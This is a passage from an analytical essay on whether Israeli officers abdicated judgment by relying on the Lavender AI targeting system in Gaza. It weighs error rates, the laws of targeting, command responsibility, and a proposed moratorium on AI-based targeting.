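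One officer also trusted the machine for a reason Raz would recognise. In Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, the officer recalls that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that "the machine did it coldly". The London Review of Books quotes the same officer as having "much more trust in a statistical mechanism". An authority can help a person act on the reasons she already has by bypassing her anger.

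These grounds justified much less reliance than the officers placed on them. If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male could not reveal that a man had been wrongly marked. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations, so the 90 per cent accuracy figure may deserve less confidence than a random sample suggests.

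A better procedure also existed. The sources in Arab News said that before the war, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off. Distrust of a grieving soldier's judgment is a reason to prefer Lavender to that soldier alone, but it isn't a reason to use Lavender without then examining the file properly.

Even a correct label of membership does not establish that killing a man justifies the deaths of his family. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* fairly points out in the army's defence that Abraham's 2024 investigation itself describes strikes as subject to an examination of collateral damage, so the 20 seconds were not the whole process. The strength of this defence depends on what the examination involved. If someone considered whether killing this man justified the expected deaths, a person made the judgment that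 Lavender couldn't make. If staff only compared an estimate of deaths with a ceiling, nobody made that judgment, unless the person who set the ceiling had reasoned about cases like this one.

On this version, the army's reliance on Lavender was an abdication, more because of how the army adopted the system than because of the 20-second reviews. Whoever approved its wide use knew the error rate and removed the step that could have caught many of the errors. The officers at the screens worked under something close to a quota, with superiors shouting at them for more targets. One told The Guardian that he had "zero added-value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval. He apparently knew that his judgment made no difference and kept approving targets, which makes him partly responsible too.

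Abdication may be too mild a charge against Israel's leaders. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets." Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing and that AI gave them the means to do it and made it look legal. If he is right, those leaders used their own judgment to do something much worse than defer to a machine.

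### If the army's account is right

If analysts really used Lavender to decide whose files to open, and then examined each person independently, the system was a search tool. A search tool can be worth using even if it is fairly inaccurate, and in that case the analysts did not abdicate their judgment by starting from its results.

The size of the list doesn't refute this version. If each examination took half an hour, 37,000 of them would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in a little over three weeks. An army at war could find 100 analysts. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the army also doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

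The army's reply is weak because it mostly describes what its directives require. An analyst can be under orders to examine every target independently and still spend 20 seconds on each, especially if his superiors want more targets. Both accounts might therefore be partly true, if the rules were sound but analysts did not always follow them. The accounts do contradict each other on whether officers had permission to adopt the lists without checking them. Records of how long analysts spent on each person, what they consulted and how many people they rejected would do much to settle the dispute. A rejection rate of about one in ten would suggest that analysts were catching the errors, while a rate near zero would mean the directives made little difference.

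The Cove argues that, whichever side is right, either the army's procedures could not cope with the pace, or they were adequate but the army can't demonstrate this to outsiders. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, goes further and presents an analysis that concludes that Lavender violates humanitarian law. That conclusion is much easier to support on the officers' version of events than on the army's.

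### When relying on a system is lawful

Legal standards overlap with the question of abdication, though abdication is not itself a legal test. Commanders have always relied on other people's analysis, so relying on a system can meet the "reasonable commander" standard. The officer needs some reason to believe that the system works on this kind of target, and no sign that it has gone wrong in this case. Deliberately avoiding questions about either does not make her reliance reasonable.

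Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, describes the reasonable commander standard as relatively subjective, which leaves commanders wide discretion. He expects AI to narrow that discretion, because software needs precise parameters where the law has open-ended terms. This might expose some bad decisions, but it could also make officers afraid to depart from an AI system's score if investigators started treating the score as what a reasonable commander would have believed.

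An army must do everything feasible to verify a target, meaning whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, given humanitarian and military considerations. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, argues that an army cannot choose methods that shorten the time for verification and then use the lack of time as an excuse.

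A military lawyer could answer that speed is a military consideration, since an army that strikes slowly gives the enemy time to act. This is convincing when the enemy controls the timing. If a launcher will fire in two minutes, a four-minute check isn't feasible. The argument is hard to apply to a man asleep at home. By the officers' account of Lavender, the army chose to strike men in their houses because they were easy to find there, and most would presumably still have been there after a longer check. The checks took 20 seconds mainly because the army wanted more targets.

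The rule that attackers must treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. If the slightest doubt counted, hardly any strike would be lawful. A 10 per cent error rate is well above the slightest doubt, particularly for an officer who knows nothing about a man except that the system marked him. She hasn't resolved the doubt about him just because the system is usually right about the people it marks. If opening his file might resolve it and there is time, the duty to verify requires her to open the file before considering whether the error rate is low enough.

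Vestner lists doubt among the parts of the law that AI is likely to make more objective. In practice, someone would have to choose a threshold, perhaps 90 or 99 per cent, and an army that builds one into its software should have to defend that choice openly.

Villar doubts that an officer who approves a ready-made target can satisfy these duties at all. Whether a civilian has lost his protection depends on what he is doing at the time. But a system that produces target profiles has picked out the features it treats as relevant, and the officer approving a profile no longer sees the context that gives those features meaning. Villar has no such objection to tools that only present information and leave people to work out who is a lawful target.

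Her distinction is useful, but she draws it too sharply. An officer with the access and time to review the intercepts and images behind a profile can recover much of the context. The objection does hold for an officer who sees only a name and a score, and so has no way to recover that context.

Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, which The Cove names as the basis of command responsibility, commanders further up must also prevent and suppress violations by their subordinates. A superior is responsible if he knew, or had information that should have enabled him to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures within his power to stop it.

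These rules apply to how a commander's officers use targeting software. Because software is not a subordinate, the rules don't make her answerable for its errors as they would for an officer's. If she learns that her staff approve everything the software marks within 20 seconds and that one mark in ten is wrong, she has the kind of information that Article 86 describes. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so convicting her would be harder, and an army can break the law through careless reliance without any individual in it being guilty of a war crime.

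### Whether responsibility survives outsourcing

Some philosophers think that handing work to a machine does not reduce a person's responsibility for it. In *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing*, Gubka, Mindt and Schneider (2025) argue that researchers who use AI enhancements, such as brain implants, to do some of their thinking are no less responsible for mistakes in the final product, although the people who designed, marketed and sold the enhancement may sometimes share the responsibility.

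*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18s take off from American aircraft carriers. During the catapult launch, the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and the pilot keeps her hands off the stick because correcting the angle by hand makes a crash more likely. She remains responsible while the computer flies the aircraft. Kahn expects armed forces to write rules assigning responsibility for accidents with AI, as they already do for ships that run aground.

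Reliance is easier to justify in both examples than in targeting. A researcher can retract a paper. The pilot relies on a system designed for exactly this manoeuvre, she shares the danger if it fails, and the flight manual requires her to monitor the launch closely. An officer approving a strike from a distant headquarters usually has none of these advantages. But the main point also applies to targeting, because using software does not cancel the officer's duty to the people she might kill. In Parry and Viehoff's terms, following the best guidance available may not free her from blame or claims for compensation.

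Filler agrees that responsibility stays with people, and blames any gap in accountability on deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. He worries about how the software affects the people who bear that responsibility. He describes machine outputs as "moral insulation" because they put layers of calculation, confidence scores and procedure between a leader and a killing, and she begins to experience the killing as something the system authorised. He also calls this a "moral car wash".

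These accounts are compatible because Gubka and colleagues and Kahn describe who is responsible, while Filler describes who feels responsible and who ends up being blamed. A person can be fully responsible for a death and yet feel untroubled because the system produced a score of 0.94 beforehand. Filler adds that senior leaders may plead a lack of knowledge or control, so that accountability falls on the operator, who had the least power over the system. Keeping logs only partly solves this because, as Filler points out, being able to reconstruct how a system reached an output is different from having a person who must answer for acting on it.

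Someone should also answer for the decision to rely on a system. Suppose a general approves one after a test in which it was right about nine in ten of the people it marked, and his staff then strike 1,000 of the people it marks without further checks. He should have expected about 100 of those strikes to hit the wrong person. But an officer who approves one strike sees only one man who is probably a fighter, and an investigator may later find her decision reasonable. Ben Daniel makes a related complaint that judging attacks one at a time under the laws of war reveals little about the overall result when an army produces targets by the thousand.

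An army could make someone answerable for relying on a targeting system by recording who approved that reliance, for which questions, in which places and for how long. If the approval lapsed whenever the supplier changed the model, someone would have to approve the new version by name. An officer approving a strike would then know whom to question about the system, and a bereaved family could hold that person to account as well as the officer.

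### The proposed moratorium

In its June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations that it helped found, in calling on states to stop using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states had met several conditions. Systems that contribute to the use of force could not use unreliable data or data gathered in violation of human rights, or operate at a speed or scale beyond what their users can mentally cope with. Decisions about life and death would have to involve informed deliberation, and every system would have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

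The organisation gives three main reasons for the moratorium. Armies are fielding these systems faster than anyone can test them, so the testing happens in combat. The speed of attacks leaves too little time for precautions. And the software tends to weaken the judgment it is supposed to support, because people over-trust outputs whose flaws they can't see. Experiments on this last point conflict, as the Israeli and Australian studies show, but the argument about testing doesn't depend on them. An officer can't have adequate grounds for relying on a system that nobody has tested in conditions like hers, so for many systems now in use, the moratorium would prohibit reliance that already counts as abdication under the grounds account.

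Filler rejects prohibition. He argues that a commander who chooses a less discriminating human process over a more precise and tightly constrained AI system accepts avoidable deaths to keep herself free of guilt. Kahn, who wrote before Human Rights Watch made its call, thinks that armed forces should avoid adopting AI too slowly or too carelessly, and that they are well placed to manage the risks because they can test systems and control how their people train and work. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post, says software can help planners choose the direction of an attack so that the blast reaches an open space and not the building next door, a benefit that a ban might remove.

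Filler's argument is strong wherever someone has shown that a system kills fewer civilians than the best human alternative. The figures from Somalia don't show this for Maven, and an army that keeps its error rates secret has little right to ask for the benefit of the doubt. But human targeting also kills people by mistake, as it did at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Under a moratorium, staffs would return to human targeting, and some of the people the software would have spared would die.

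The phrase "the basis for targeting decisions" clearly covers a list of people to kill, but it is less clear whether it covers software that warns planners that a building has become a school or estimates who is living next door. Stopping those uses would be hard to justify, since their errors mostly lead to a delay or a missed target. A narrower moratorium could bar the use of AI to nominate people or buildings for attack until an independent party has tested it for that purpose. This would meet most of Filler's objection and still stop what the officers in Gaza described.

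Either version would be hard to enforce, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a target came from a machine. Human Rights Watch also asks states to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force and how it affects civilians. States could do this without agreeing to a moratorium, and an army that believes its systems save lives would gain the most from publishing the results.
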